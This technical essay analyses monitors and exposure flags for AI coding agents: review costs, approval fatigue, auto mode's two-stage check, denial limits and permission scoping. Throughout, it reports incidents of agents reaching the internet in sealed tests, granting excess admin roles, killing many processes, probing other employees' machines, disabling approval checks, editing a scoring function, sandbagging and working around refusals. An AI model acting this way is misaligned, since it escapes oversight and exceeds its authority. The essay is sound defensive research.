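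A broad rule can produce many flags before filtering. In 2026, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during tests that were supposed to be sealed off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

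Like an exposure flag, the first scan searched for a visible sign, regardless of the model's motives. Only about one flag in 2.3 million led to a serious incident, if each incident counts once. At ten minutes per flag, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to review them all. An exposure flag should be much more precise, because a change to a firewall is far stronger evidence than a web address in a transcript. Anthropic could also use a very broad scan because a model was going to read the results.

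### A million agent actions a day

Nobody seems to have published the precision of an exposure flag on a large group of agents, but an invented case shows what it depends on. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day. Of these, 5,000 expand the attack surface, and ten of the 5,000 are harmful. A monitor that flags all 5,000 has a precision of

$$\frac{10}{5{,}000} = 0.2\%$$

If those ten are the only harmful actions, the false positive rate is only about 0.5%, because the monitor doesn't flag 995,000 harmless actions. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the monitor catches every harmful opening and passes 99.5% of harmless actions. But at ten minutes per flag, reviewing a day's flags would take 833 hours, which would require more than 100 people working eight hours each.

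Now suppose that the company adds a check on authorisation, which compares each flagged action with what the user asked for. It clears 95% of the harmless flags and wrongly clears 10% of the harmful ones. The flags that remain are

$$0.05 \times 4{,}990 + 0.90 \times 10 \approx 259$$

Nine of these are harmful, so precision rises to 3.5%. Review takes 43 hours, which five or six people can manage. The improvement depends heavily on how many harmless flags the check can clear:

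| Harmless flags cleared | Flags left per day | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no check) | 5,000 | 0.2% | 833 |
| 80% | 1,007 | 0.9% | 168 |
| 95% | 259 | 3.5% | 43 |
| 99% | 59 | 15% | 10 |

In every row with a check, one harmful action a day gets through without review. That may be optimistic, since Claude Code's checking model missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test, often because it wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. If the check in this example cleared 17% of harmful flags and 95% of harmless ones, precision would barely change (3.2% instead of 3.5%), but nearly two harmful actions a day would get through. An operator who tuned the check only on precision could easily miss that increase.

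Reviewers may also have less work than the number of flags suggests. An agent that sets up 20 test servers in one session opens 20 ports for the same reason, and a reviewer can review them all together. The 1,101 alerts from the attack on the database server needed only one investigation.

### When a review is worth its cost

Low precision doesn't by itself make a flag useless. A smoke detector that goes off for toast 500 times for every fire might still be worth having, if checking the kitchen is quick and fires are expensive. A review is worth doing when

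$$p \times r \times L > C$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the flagged action is harmful, $r$ is the chance that the reviewer recognises the harm and stops it in time, $L$ is the loss if nobody stops it, and $C$ is the cost of the review.

Suppose a ten-minute review costs $20 and the reviewer would stop 80% of harmful actions. Without the authorisation check, $p$ is 0.2%, so a review pays only if the potential loss is above $12,500. With the check, $p$ is 3.5%, and the threshold falls to about $720. A page of test results may not be worth $12,500, but a cloud role with full administrative control could easily cost a company millions. Flags from the same rule can therefore be worth reviewing for cloud roles but not for ports on disposable test machines. If the company can't review everything, it should start with the flags that have the highest $p \times r \times L$ per dollar of review.

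Of these quantities, $r$ is probably the easiest to overestimate. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 full-time analysts each reviewed six past alarms from their own security centre, with about five minutes for each alarm. They made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases (83%). Two of the alarms were real threats. Nine analysts recognised one and ten recognised the other, which suggests an $r$ of about 79% for people with proper tools and time.

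Only 39% of the analysts' explanations identified the actual cause of the alarm. In one case, developers' ordinary network traffic triggered an alarm. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed it, but only one could explain why it was harmless, and some said it just felt normal. Dismissing exposure flags without being able to explain them would be risky, because an open port looks the same whether an attacker or a developer wants it open.

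The analysts did best on an alarm from the company's own vulnerability scanner. All 12 dismissed it and eight explained why, using a company database that identified the machine. An exposure flag should come with similar context, such as the user's request and the machine's purpose.

A third of the alarms in the study were real threats. Analysts may be less alert when only one flag in 29, or one in 500, is a real threat, so 79% is probably too high for the company in the example.

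Delay also reduces $r$. Uber's analysts found that credentials had often leaked outside the company before an alert appeared. The decoy machine at the University of Dhaka came under attack less than an hour after going online. If a reviewer doesn't look at a badly protected port until the next morning, the right decision may come too late.

### Approval fatigue

So far the review rule has treated each review separately, but false alarms also make reviewers worse at spotting dangerous actions. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and got worse as their sessions went on. The automatic check refused 89% and performed consistently throughout.

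A person who is clicking through prompts adds almost nothing to a decent automatic check. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Anthropic was testing its own product in a mock environment, and the experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false alarm rate alongside the 89%. It does report that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business software firm, include a block, and takes this as a sign that the check is useful without slowing legitimate work. That is hard to judge without knowing how many of those blocks were justified. The decline over a session may also partly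 reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest also saw the most prompts.

Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved commands by hand, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

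The testers' 13.6% and the security analysts' 79% are compatible because the two groups worked under different conditions. The analysts' whole task was to judge alarms, and they had records to consult and several minutes for each. The testers were trying to finish some coding, and the prompts interrupted them. This suggests sending exposure flags to people who review them as a separate job, rather than interrupting the user each time. Despite the result of its experiment, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

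People who get too many prompts also find ways to stop them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that automatically approve some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. At some point, 62% had turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of these users presumably worked in sandboxes, where this was reasonable. Still, a flag that fires too often can leave the operator with less monitoring than a narrower one would.

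Professional reviewers can also get used to dismissing alarms. During the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target, a security team in Bangalore passed an alarm about the attackers' software to the team in Minneapolis, which ignored it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that mistrust of the alarms may have been part of the reason.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flag flawed training environments, such as ones where a model can earn rewards by cheating. By spring 2026 the company was creating environments faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise.

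Fatigue strengthens the case for filtering flags before people see them, even if the filter discards some harmful ones. Suppose the company with a million agent actions a day has six reviewers. Without the authorisation check, each reviewer gets 833 flags a day and has about 35 seconds for each. With the check, each gets 43 flags and has about ten minutes for each, but the check discards one of the day's ten harmful flags. If the reviewers' catch rates were like those of Anthropic's testers, 5% when overloaded and 17% when fresh, they would stop one harmful action every two days without the check and about three with it.

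## Combining the flag with a trusted monitor

In practice, the authorisation check in the last example would probably be a trusted monitor. An operator then has to decide how the flag and the monitor should work together. There are four main designs:

- The flag decides which actions the monitor reads.
- The flag feeds into the monitor's score.
- The flag sends the action straight to a person, whatever the monitor's score.
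- The flag overrides the monitor, so that the software stops the action even if the monitor considers it safe.

The choice depends on how much a flag reveals on its own and how much the monitor adds to it.

### How the evidence adds up

Suppose that 1 agent action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the flag fires on 60% of harmful actions and 0.5% of harmless ones. The other 40% of harmful actions do their damage without adding exposure, for example by deleting files. These are invented rates, but they are enough to show how the arithmetic works. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

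$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. For the flag it is 0.60/0.005, or 120. The odds that an action is harmful start at 1:9,999, so a flag raises them to 120:9,999, a probability of about 1.2%. Nearly 99 in 100 flagged actions are still harmless because harmful actions are so rare.

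Now suppose that the monitor gives the action a high score, and that high scores are 50 times likelier for harmful actions than for harmless ones. If the two signals are independent, the operator can multiply again:

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 120 \times 50 \approx 0.60$$

Odds of 0.60 are a probability of about 37.5%. In base-10 logarithms, the starting odds are about −4, the flag adds 2.08 and the monitor adds 1.70, for a total of −0.22, where zero would mean even odds.

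The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence. It lowers the probability of harm only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 25,000, because 40% of harmful actions don't trigger the flag.

It helps to count actions instead of multiplying odds. Suppose the monitor gives high scores to 50% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, which makes the ratio of 50. A million actions would then divide up like this:

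| | Harmful | Harmless | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and high score | 30 | 50 | 37.5% |
| Flag only | 30 | 4,950 | 0.6% |
| High score only | 20 | 9,950 | 0.2% |
| Neither | 20 | 984,950 | 0.002% |

An operator with time for 80 reviews should use them on the first row. That would still leave 70 of the 100 harmful actions unreviewed.

### When both signals make the same mistake

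The 37.5% figure holds only if harmless flagged actions are no more likely to get a high score than harmless unflagged ones. That assumption is probably too optimistic. An agent that sets up servers routinely opens ports, creates keys and grants roles, and a cautious monitor may give those actions high scores for the same reason they are flagged.

The correct calculation uses the monitor's likelihood ratio among flagged actions only:

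$$\frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{flag, harmful})}{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{flag, harmless})}$$

Suppose the monitor still gives high scores to half of the harmful flagged actions. The result then depends on how often it gives them to harmless flagged actions:

| Harmless flagged actions with a high score | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 50 | 37.5% |
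| 5% | 10 | 10.7% |
| 10% | 5 | 5.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.2% |

In the last row, the monitor adds no information because its score only repeats the flag. The two signals can also miss the same harmful actions. If the monitor recognises harmful actions mostly by the exposure they create, it will overlook the same deletions as the flag, and using both will catch little more than using one.

An operator can measure the overlap on harmless actions fairly easily. In the example, about 5,000 of a million actions are harmless but flagged, and the operator only has to count how many of those also got a high score. The overlap on harmful actions is much harder to measure because only 60 of them are flagged, and the operator may not know which ones they are.

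A language model monitor may share errors with the agent it reviews. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote a warning from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR used AI to help read about 1,300 transcripts from the July intrusion at Hugging Face, and noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol frequently adopted the reviewed agent's point of view without questioning it. A detector that compares firewall rules can't make this error. Its errors come from things like an incomplete baseline or a wrong label. This is a good reason to pair a language model with a simple rule instead of a second language model.

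The operator can also break independence by accident. If the monitor's input includes the flag, its score already reflects that evidence, and multiplying by 120 afterwards counts it twice. In that case, the operator should skip the multiplication and measure how well the final score performs.

### What the four designs cost

The table below compares the designs on the same million actions, assuming the signals are independent. The last column counts harmful actions that the software doesn't stop and no person sees.

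| Design | Actions the monitor reads | What happens | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag selects what the monitor reads | 5,060 | 80 go to people | 70 |
| Combined score, both signals needed | 1,000,000 | 80 go to people | 70 |
| Combined score, either signal enough | 1,000,000 | 15,030 go to people | 20 |
| The flag goes straight to a person | None | 5,060 go to people | 40 |
| The flag overrides the monitor | None | The software stops 5,060 | 40 |

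**The monitor reads only flagged actions.** These are about 1 action in 200, so monitoring takes little compute and the operator can use a better monitor. Flagging a harmless action adds only one extra reading by a model. But even a good monitor can't catch an action that was never flagged, and nobody else reviews a flagged action that the monitor wrongly clears.

OpenAI's Codex uses this type of design, but with the boundary of the agent's sandbox in place of the exposure flag. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than when users approved actions by hand.

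The operator also has to plan for a monitor that gives no answer. Hall and Thompson wanted to test two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, as auditors of agent transcripts, but both models refused. The researchers suspected that a different prompt would have fixed this. If the software treats a refusal as "nothing suspicious", it will let through every action that the monitor refuses to check.

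**The flag feeds into the monitor's score.** The monitor now has to read every action. With yes-or-no signals and a budget of 80 reviews, the operator pays for nearly 200 times as much reading and gets the same result. The design is worth the money only if the monitor gives finer-grained scores or the operator can review more actions. It can then catch an obviously destructive command that adds no exposure, but only if the monitor's evidence is strong. Suppose a flagged action has a score that is 50 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. The unflagged command would need a score about 15,000 times as common among harmful actions to rank equal with it.

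In this design, each signal can partly correct the other's mistakes. The risk is that the monitor gives the flag too much or too little weight. Something similar happened when Anthropic gave auto mode's checking model more facts about its environment. Anthropic reports that, on a set of synthetic attacks the company had not seen, the model caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The change clearly improved detection overall. An exposure flag might not help as much, since it may give the monitor no useful information if it appears on hundreds of routine actions.

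**The flag goes straight to a person.** The monitor can't clear the flag, so its mistakes don't affect flagged actions. It can still review unflagged ones. But every mistaken or harmless flag takes up a person's time, so this design is practical only for a few rare and dangerous kinds of exposure, such as a new cloud role with full administrative control.

OpenAI pages people only for its most serious internal alerts, and only after automated systems have looked at the activity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing when reviewers are unsure seems right for rare alerts, but with thousands of exposure flags a day, it would stop a great deal of legitimate work.

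**The flag overrides the monitor.** This takes no review time and always gives the same answer. A monitor that has misread the user's request can't let a flagged action through. But if the flag is wrong, or the user wanted the port open, the work stops and the monitor can't let it continue. In the example, the software would stop 5,000 harmless actions.

Claude Code's rule against sending private data out works this way, and Anthropic lets organisations add more of these "hard deny" rules. A user who still wants a forbidden action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An organisation could write a hard deny for new exposure, but if it stopped people several times a day, they would presumably start leaving auto mode routinely. The monitor would then no longer check the actions where it was most needed.

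An operator can use different designs for different actions. A flag for public access to a production database could override the monitor, a new administrator role could go to a person for review, and an ordinary port could go to the monitor with details of who can reach it.

### Auto mode's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode is a real product feature whose checking model works in two stages, combining a cautious filter with a more careful judge.

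In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and has instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model gets the same input again, but with a final instruction to reason carefully. The second stage can clear a flag from the first but can't catch anything that the first let through. Reusing the input lets the system keep most of its earlier processing, which reduces the compute needed for the second stage.

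Anthropic measured the error rates when it introduced auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checking model:

| | Real traffic wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic attempts to send data out missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but it also released roughly five of the 49 or so overeager actions that the first stage had caught. It cleared about 95% of the harmless flags and 11% of the harmful ones, close to the rates for the invented authorisation check in the false-alarm example.

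These rates also give likelihood ratios. A flag from the first stage is about 11 times more likely for an overeager action than for ordinary traffic (0.934/0.085). A block from both stages is about 208 times more likely (0.83/0.004), so the second stage multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 19. This factor already accounts for errors that the stages share, because the second stage runs only on actions that the first has flagged.

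The second ratio may be far off because it is based on only 52 cases. A 17% miss rate is about nine missed actions. If those 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30% (a 95% confidence interval). Anthropic would need about 600 cases to estimate the rate to within three percentage points. The first stage's 6.6% works out to 3.4 of the 52 actions, so it is presumably an average over several runs.

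The sample wasn't random either, because Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch. The sample is also too small to give a separate miss rate for new ports, keys or roles.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the second stage can only clear flags, so it can only reduce wrong blocks and add misses. Based on 10,000 actions, the true rate of wrong blocks in ordinary traffic is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%, at least for people who work like Anthropic's employees.

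These results don't test auto mode, a permission system, against a deliberately deceptive agent. Anthropic tuned the checking model to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. The larger synthetic set includes many disguised attempts to send data out, but people or models generated them for the test, and none came from an agent pursuing its own plan. An agent that knows about a rule may adapt to it, and ordinary traffic cannot show how a flag performs against an agent that has adapted.

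An exposure flag could replace the first stage. With the rates assumed earlier, it would pass only 0.5% of harmless actions to the second stage instead of 8.5%, and it wouldn't need a model. But it would catch only 60% of harmful actions instead of 93%. Using both makes more sense, because the second stage would then also check any new exposure that the first stage's quick yes-or-no answer didn't flag.

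### Judging effects and judging purposes

A trusted monitor is usually weaker than the agent, but this matters less if the monitor only has to judge what an action does. The effect of a firewall command depends mostly on the command and the current settings, so a fairly weak model can often work out that the command will open a port to everyone.

To judge an action's purpose, the monitor needs information about what the user asked for, what the project normally does and what else the agent could have done. The command alone may not reveal the purpose. For example, the command that adds the dashboard agent's SSH key is the same whatever the reason for adding it.

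Auto mode's errors fit this explanation. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Hall and Thompson provide some further evidence. They had AI auditors read transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled for reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, where an agent deliberately performs below its ability. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the strongest auditor caught nearly all the reward hacking but only about 80% of the sandbagging.

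Reward hacking often leaves visible evidence. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 changed a scoring function so that every answer would pass. Sandbagging can look just like honest failure, so an auditor has to work out whether the agent was trying. These cases are hard to compare directly, though, because o3 also described its cheating in written reasoning that the auditors could read. METR's sandbagging cases typically came from models that researchers had instructed to do badly, with those instructions edited out of the reasoning afterwards.

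A weaker model is also worse at judging effects. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and recognising what the user wanted, but they don't say which ability improved more. Some effects are hard even for a strong model to work out, as when a script builds its command from several files.

A detector can do part of this work for the monitor. Suppose it reports that an agent has made port 8080 reachable by anyone, with no expiry date, and attaches the user's request to let one colleague see the page. The monitor then doesn't have to interpret a firewall command and can focus on whether the request covers that much access. Models make many of their mistakes on questions about permission like this one, but it is much narrower than asking whether the agent is misbehaving.

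### Single actions and whole sessions

A monitor that reads one action at a time works well when that action is plainly dangerous. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. According to Anthropic, auto mode caught the commands before they ran. Catching them required little context from the hours of earlier work.

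Other dangers come from a combination of steps. Suppose an agent starts a test database that has no password and that only programs on the same machine can reach. This is common and fairly safe. Two hours later, the user asks for remote access to a web page, and the agent sets up a program that forwards outside connections to every local port. This also opens the database to strangers, though on its own it may look like a reasonable way to share the page. An exposure flag could detect the change in network access, but the monitor has to check what the agent did two hours earlier to learn that the database has no password.

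OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the general problem in an internal model that can work on a task for very long periods. In one session, the model was supposed to solve a problem but tried to recover other systems' private solutions. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a session can look acceptable even though the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops.

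The session monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations where the model had previously misbehaved. With the new safeguards, OpenAI caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and judged all the remaining misses low-severity.

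This is encouraging but hard to evaluate, because OpenAI gives neither the number of situations nor a false alarm rate. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after it restored access, though it presumably relies largely on the same monitor to detect circumvention.

OpenAI describes three of the low-severity misses:

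- The model started a second coding agent with its approval checks switched off, which the task didn't require.
- After a resource disappeared, it logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried to log in to some belonging to other employees.
- It issued a command to kill every process it could on a machine, but the command timed out.

An exposure flag would have added little here. The logins used access the model already had, and killing processes creates no new exposure. Only the second agent might have counted as new exposure, if it could keep running after the session ended. Reading whole sessions and flagging new exposure therefore seem to cover fairly different problems.

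Checking every action separately also produces more false alarms per session than the rate per action suggests. If the flag fires on 0.5% of harmless actions, a session with 200 of them has a 63% chance of at least one flag, assuming flags occur independently. In practice, they would cluster in infrastructure work. Because long sessions will often contain a false alarm, the operator can't treat one flag as a reason to distrust the whole session.

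The main cost of monitoring whole sessions is reading. Suppose a session has 1,000 actions and each adds 500 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). Reading each action once takes 500,000 tokens. Rereading the session so far after every action takes

$$500 \times \frac{1{,}000 \times 1{,}001}{2} \approx 250 \text{ million tokens}$$

Reusing earlier processing would reduce the cost a lot, but it would still be high. As a rough guide, Hall and Thompson report that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used roughly $400,000 of AI services to analyze transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens.

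OpenAI deals with the cost by escalating in steps. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity on every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use increasing amounts of computing power and examine the full sequence of activity. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

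An exposure flag could trigger the monitor to read the whole session so far in the same way. At a rate of 0.5%, the 1,000-action session would produce about five flags. If they were evenly spread, rereading at each flag would take about 1.25 million tokens, or 0.5% of the tokens needed to reread after every action. The timing would also be useful, because the monitor would read just after something had opened and possibly before a stranger had found it. One more reading at the end of the session would take another 500,000 tokens and would cover sessions in which the flag never fired.

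## Blocking, approving and reversing flagged actions

A company can tolerate far more false alarms from a flag that adds a line to a log than from one that ends the agent's session. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If each mistake ended the session, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of ending this way. Claude Code instead tells the agent that the action was blocked, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job, so a mistake adds about one retry.

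The rule for when a review is worth its cost, $p \times r \times L > C$, also works for comparing responses. At the earlier company, where 0.2% of flagged actions are harmful, blocking an action might cost ten cents for a retry, asking the user $2 of their time, and ending the session $40 in lost work. If blocking or ending the session always prevents the harm, and users catch 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, then blocking is worth its cost when the potential loss is above $50, asking the user when it is above about $7,400, and ending the session when it is above $20,000.

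These costs are invented, and the ten-cent figure applies only if the agent has another way to do the job. If the developer wants the port open to everyone, the agent has no safer alternative, and blocking the action delays the task until the developer steps in.

### Five responses to a flag

| Response | Delay | Cost of a false alarm | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the action | None | Some later reading | None until someone reads the log |
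| Ask the user | Until the user answers | An interruption | Depends on how carefully the user looks |
| Block, and let the agent try another way | One check and one retry | Usually the retry | Stops this action, but not a later attempt |
| Pause the session | Until a person responds | All the agent's work waits | Stops further actions |
| End the session | A restart | Unfinished work | Stops further actions for good |

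Only logging a flagged action is too slow a response when the action opens a badly protected port. APNIC concluded from its decoy machine that attackers will find and probe any exposed system within minutes, and few companies read their logs that often. Logging is a reasonable response when the action starts a test server that accepts connections only from the same machine.

Pausing or ending a session doesn't close anything the agent has already opened. If the detector flags the dashboard's port only after the firewall has changed, the port stays open while the agent is paused. Ending the session may make things worse, because the agent can no longer identify and close what it opened. Both responses need a clean-up step to remove new exposure.

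The weakness of blocking is that the agent can try again. Suppose an agent tries three ways to open a port and the check misses 17% of such attempts, as auto mode did with overeager actions. If the misses were independent, at least one attempt would get through 43% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since the same misunderstanding would affect all three, but an agent that tries to get around refusals still makes the check less reliable.

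For this reason, when OpenAI's Codex refuses an action, it also instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user.

### Auto mode's order of precedence

Claude Code's auto mode blocks some actions unconditionally and others only until someone permits them. Anthropic's configuration guide sets out four tiers:

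1. A hard denial blocks the action. Neither an exception nor the user's request can clear it.
2. A soft denial blocks the action unless one of the next two tiers applies.
3. An exception clears a soft denial for a routine pattern.
4. An explicit request clears any remaining soft denial, if the user's message directly describes the exact action.

If $H$ and $S$ mean that a hard or soft denial matches, $E$ that an exception applies and $U$ that the user explicitly asked, then

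$$\text{Block} = H \lor (S \land \neg E \land \neg U)$$

Suppose the dashboard developer's company has added a soft denial for making any service public. The developer could clear the block by telling the agent to "open port 8080 to the internet for this afternoon's demo", but not by saying "let my colleague see the dashboard". By default, the approval covers only that action, so the agent couldn't use it to open a second port an hour later.

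The real system is less exact than the formula, because a language model reads the rules as ordinary English and can misjudge any of the four terms. The model also has to find the developer's instructions in the conversation. If the developer says "don't open any ports", auto mode treats that as a block until the developer lifts it. But in a long session, Claude Code may condense the conversation and drop the message, which also removes the block.

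Companies that need a firmer limit can write a deny rule in company-managed settings. The rule takes effect before the model sees the action, and developers can't override it. Deny rules match a tool or the wording of a command, so they work best for actions that always take the same form. An agent can open a port in too many ways for one pattern to cover them all.

### Trusted infrastructure and broad exceptions

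At first, auto mode trusts only the project folder and the code repositories linked to it, so it blocks some routine work, such as writing to the team's own cloud storage. Anthropic recommends fixing this by specifying which code hosts, storage buckets and internal domains belong to the company, and which machines count as production. The company writes these entries in plain prose, as it would for a new engineer. According to Anthropic, adding the company's code host and main internal services clears up the most common false alarms.

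Listing a service as trusted is a good remedy because it supplies a missing fact without changing the rules. The listing lets the agent send data to the service but, usefully, doesn't approve destructive or credential operations on the same infrastructure. If the developer listed the dashboard's machine, the agent could upload test results there, but the listing alone shouldn't approve the new SSH key.

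Exceptions are riskier because each developer can add a personal exception that overrides a company-wide soft denial. Someone can also remove rules by accident. If a custom list of soft denials leaves out the entry that stands for Anthropic's defaults, it replaces every built-in soft denial. The same omission in the hard-denial list removes the built-in rule against sending private data out.

Anthropic's auto mode blocks one source of bad exceptions by ignoring those stored in a project's own settings files. Otherwise, a downloaded project could come with its own permissions.

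Even a carefully worded exception may cover more than its author expected. In March, the defaults let an agent install packages that a project already listed, as long as the agent hadn't changed the list during the session. Willison pointed out that this condition offers no protection if a listed package becomes malicious and the project hasn't pinned its version. Such an attack had affected LiteLLM, a popular package, that same morning.

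People tend to grant broader approvals when they are tired of prompts. OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it runs.

An exception for new exposure should name the service, who may reach it and when the permission ends. For example, "Test dashboards may accept connections from the office network until the end of the day" would prevent many false alarms. A broader exception, such as "Opening ports on test machines is fine", would prevent more, but it would also allow the dashboard agent's worst choice about the port.

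### Three denials in a row, or twenty in a session

If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

Random mistakes would rarely trigger the handover. At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 checked actions to collect twenty wrong blocks, and the chance that any given three checks would all produce wrong blocks is about 1 in 16 million. But real mistakes cluster. If the settings don't identify a storage bucket as the company's, auto mode may block every attempt to use it. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the checking model lacks context, so a handover is often a reason to fix the settings.

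Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Older refusals drop out of that count, whereas auto mode's total keeps growing until it reaches twenty. After a refusal in Codex, a user can approve only that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer can still refuse it.

In an unattended session, nobody is there to take over when the agent reaches either limit. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the session ended at that point. In the current version, Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This saves a night's work after a run of false alarms, but it also means the session no longer ends when an agent keeps attempting something dangerous. A company that runs agents overnight would have to add its own rule for ending such sessions.

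A count of denials also doesn't reflect how serious they are. Three blocked attempts to open test ports trigger a handover, while a single attempt to create an administrator account doesn't. Exposure flags need a separate rule that sends the most dangerous grants to a person on the first attempt.

### Read-only billing access

The billing case at Anthropic is an example of such a grant. The request was for read-only access, but Claude tried to grant full administrative control. Anthropic says that after auto mode blocked this and two other actions, Claude either found a safer approach or checked with the user.

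The monitor didn't need to know why Claude chose that role. It only had to compare two sets of permissions:

$$\text{Excess} = A(\text{granted}) \setminus A(\text{requested})$$

Here $A(\text{requested})$ contains permission to read bills and little else. $A(\text{granted})$ contains everything the account can do, so the excess includes permission to delete databases and create administrators. For the dashboard's port, the developer asked for access for one colleague, and the agent admitted all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. For the SSH key, the user requested no access, so the whole grant is excess.

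A company could automate part of this with the policy tools described earlier. It would keep a reference policy for each common request, such as "read billing data", and check whether the role the agent chose allows more than that policy does. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes how the console highlights the statement that adds access, which would help a reviewer find the problem quickly.

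Turning a request into a set of permissions is the hard part. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this step can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may call for more than the user intended. A yes-or-no comparison also does not distinguish a role that can read one extra report from one that can delete everything. The check for specific permissions could distinguish them, for instance by testing whether the role can create users.

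Agents choose excessive permissions fairly often, at least in simulations. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 tasks, each with six tools. All six tools could complete the task, but three had more power than it needed. Six models used an overpowered tool in more than 30% of tasks when at least one of the three weaker tools was still untried. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. These models are no longer the newest, so current rates may well be lower.

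In the same test, the researchers made the weaker tools fail temporarily, with problems such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose an overpowered tool 5 times at the outset, 13 times after trying one weaker tool and 35 times after trying two. An agent whose action is blocked might likewise try a more powerful role, though the study didn't test refusals. A refusal that names the excess permission would presumably help more than one that only says "denied".

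### Narrower grants

The surest way to prevent an action that expands the attack surface is to withhold the permission it requires, because even a highly capable agent can't misuse a credential it never receives. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can now work out permissions for each task, because an agent's task arrives as text. In the dashboard example, an agent with permission to edit only the dashboard's firewall rule could still have opened the port too widely, but it couldn't have added an SSH key.

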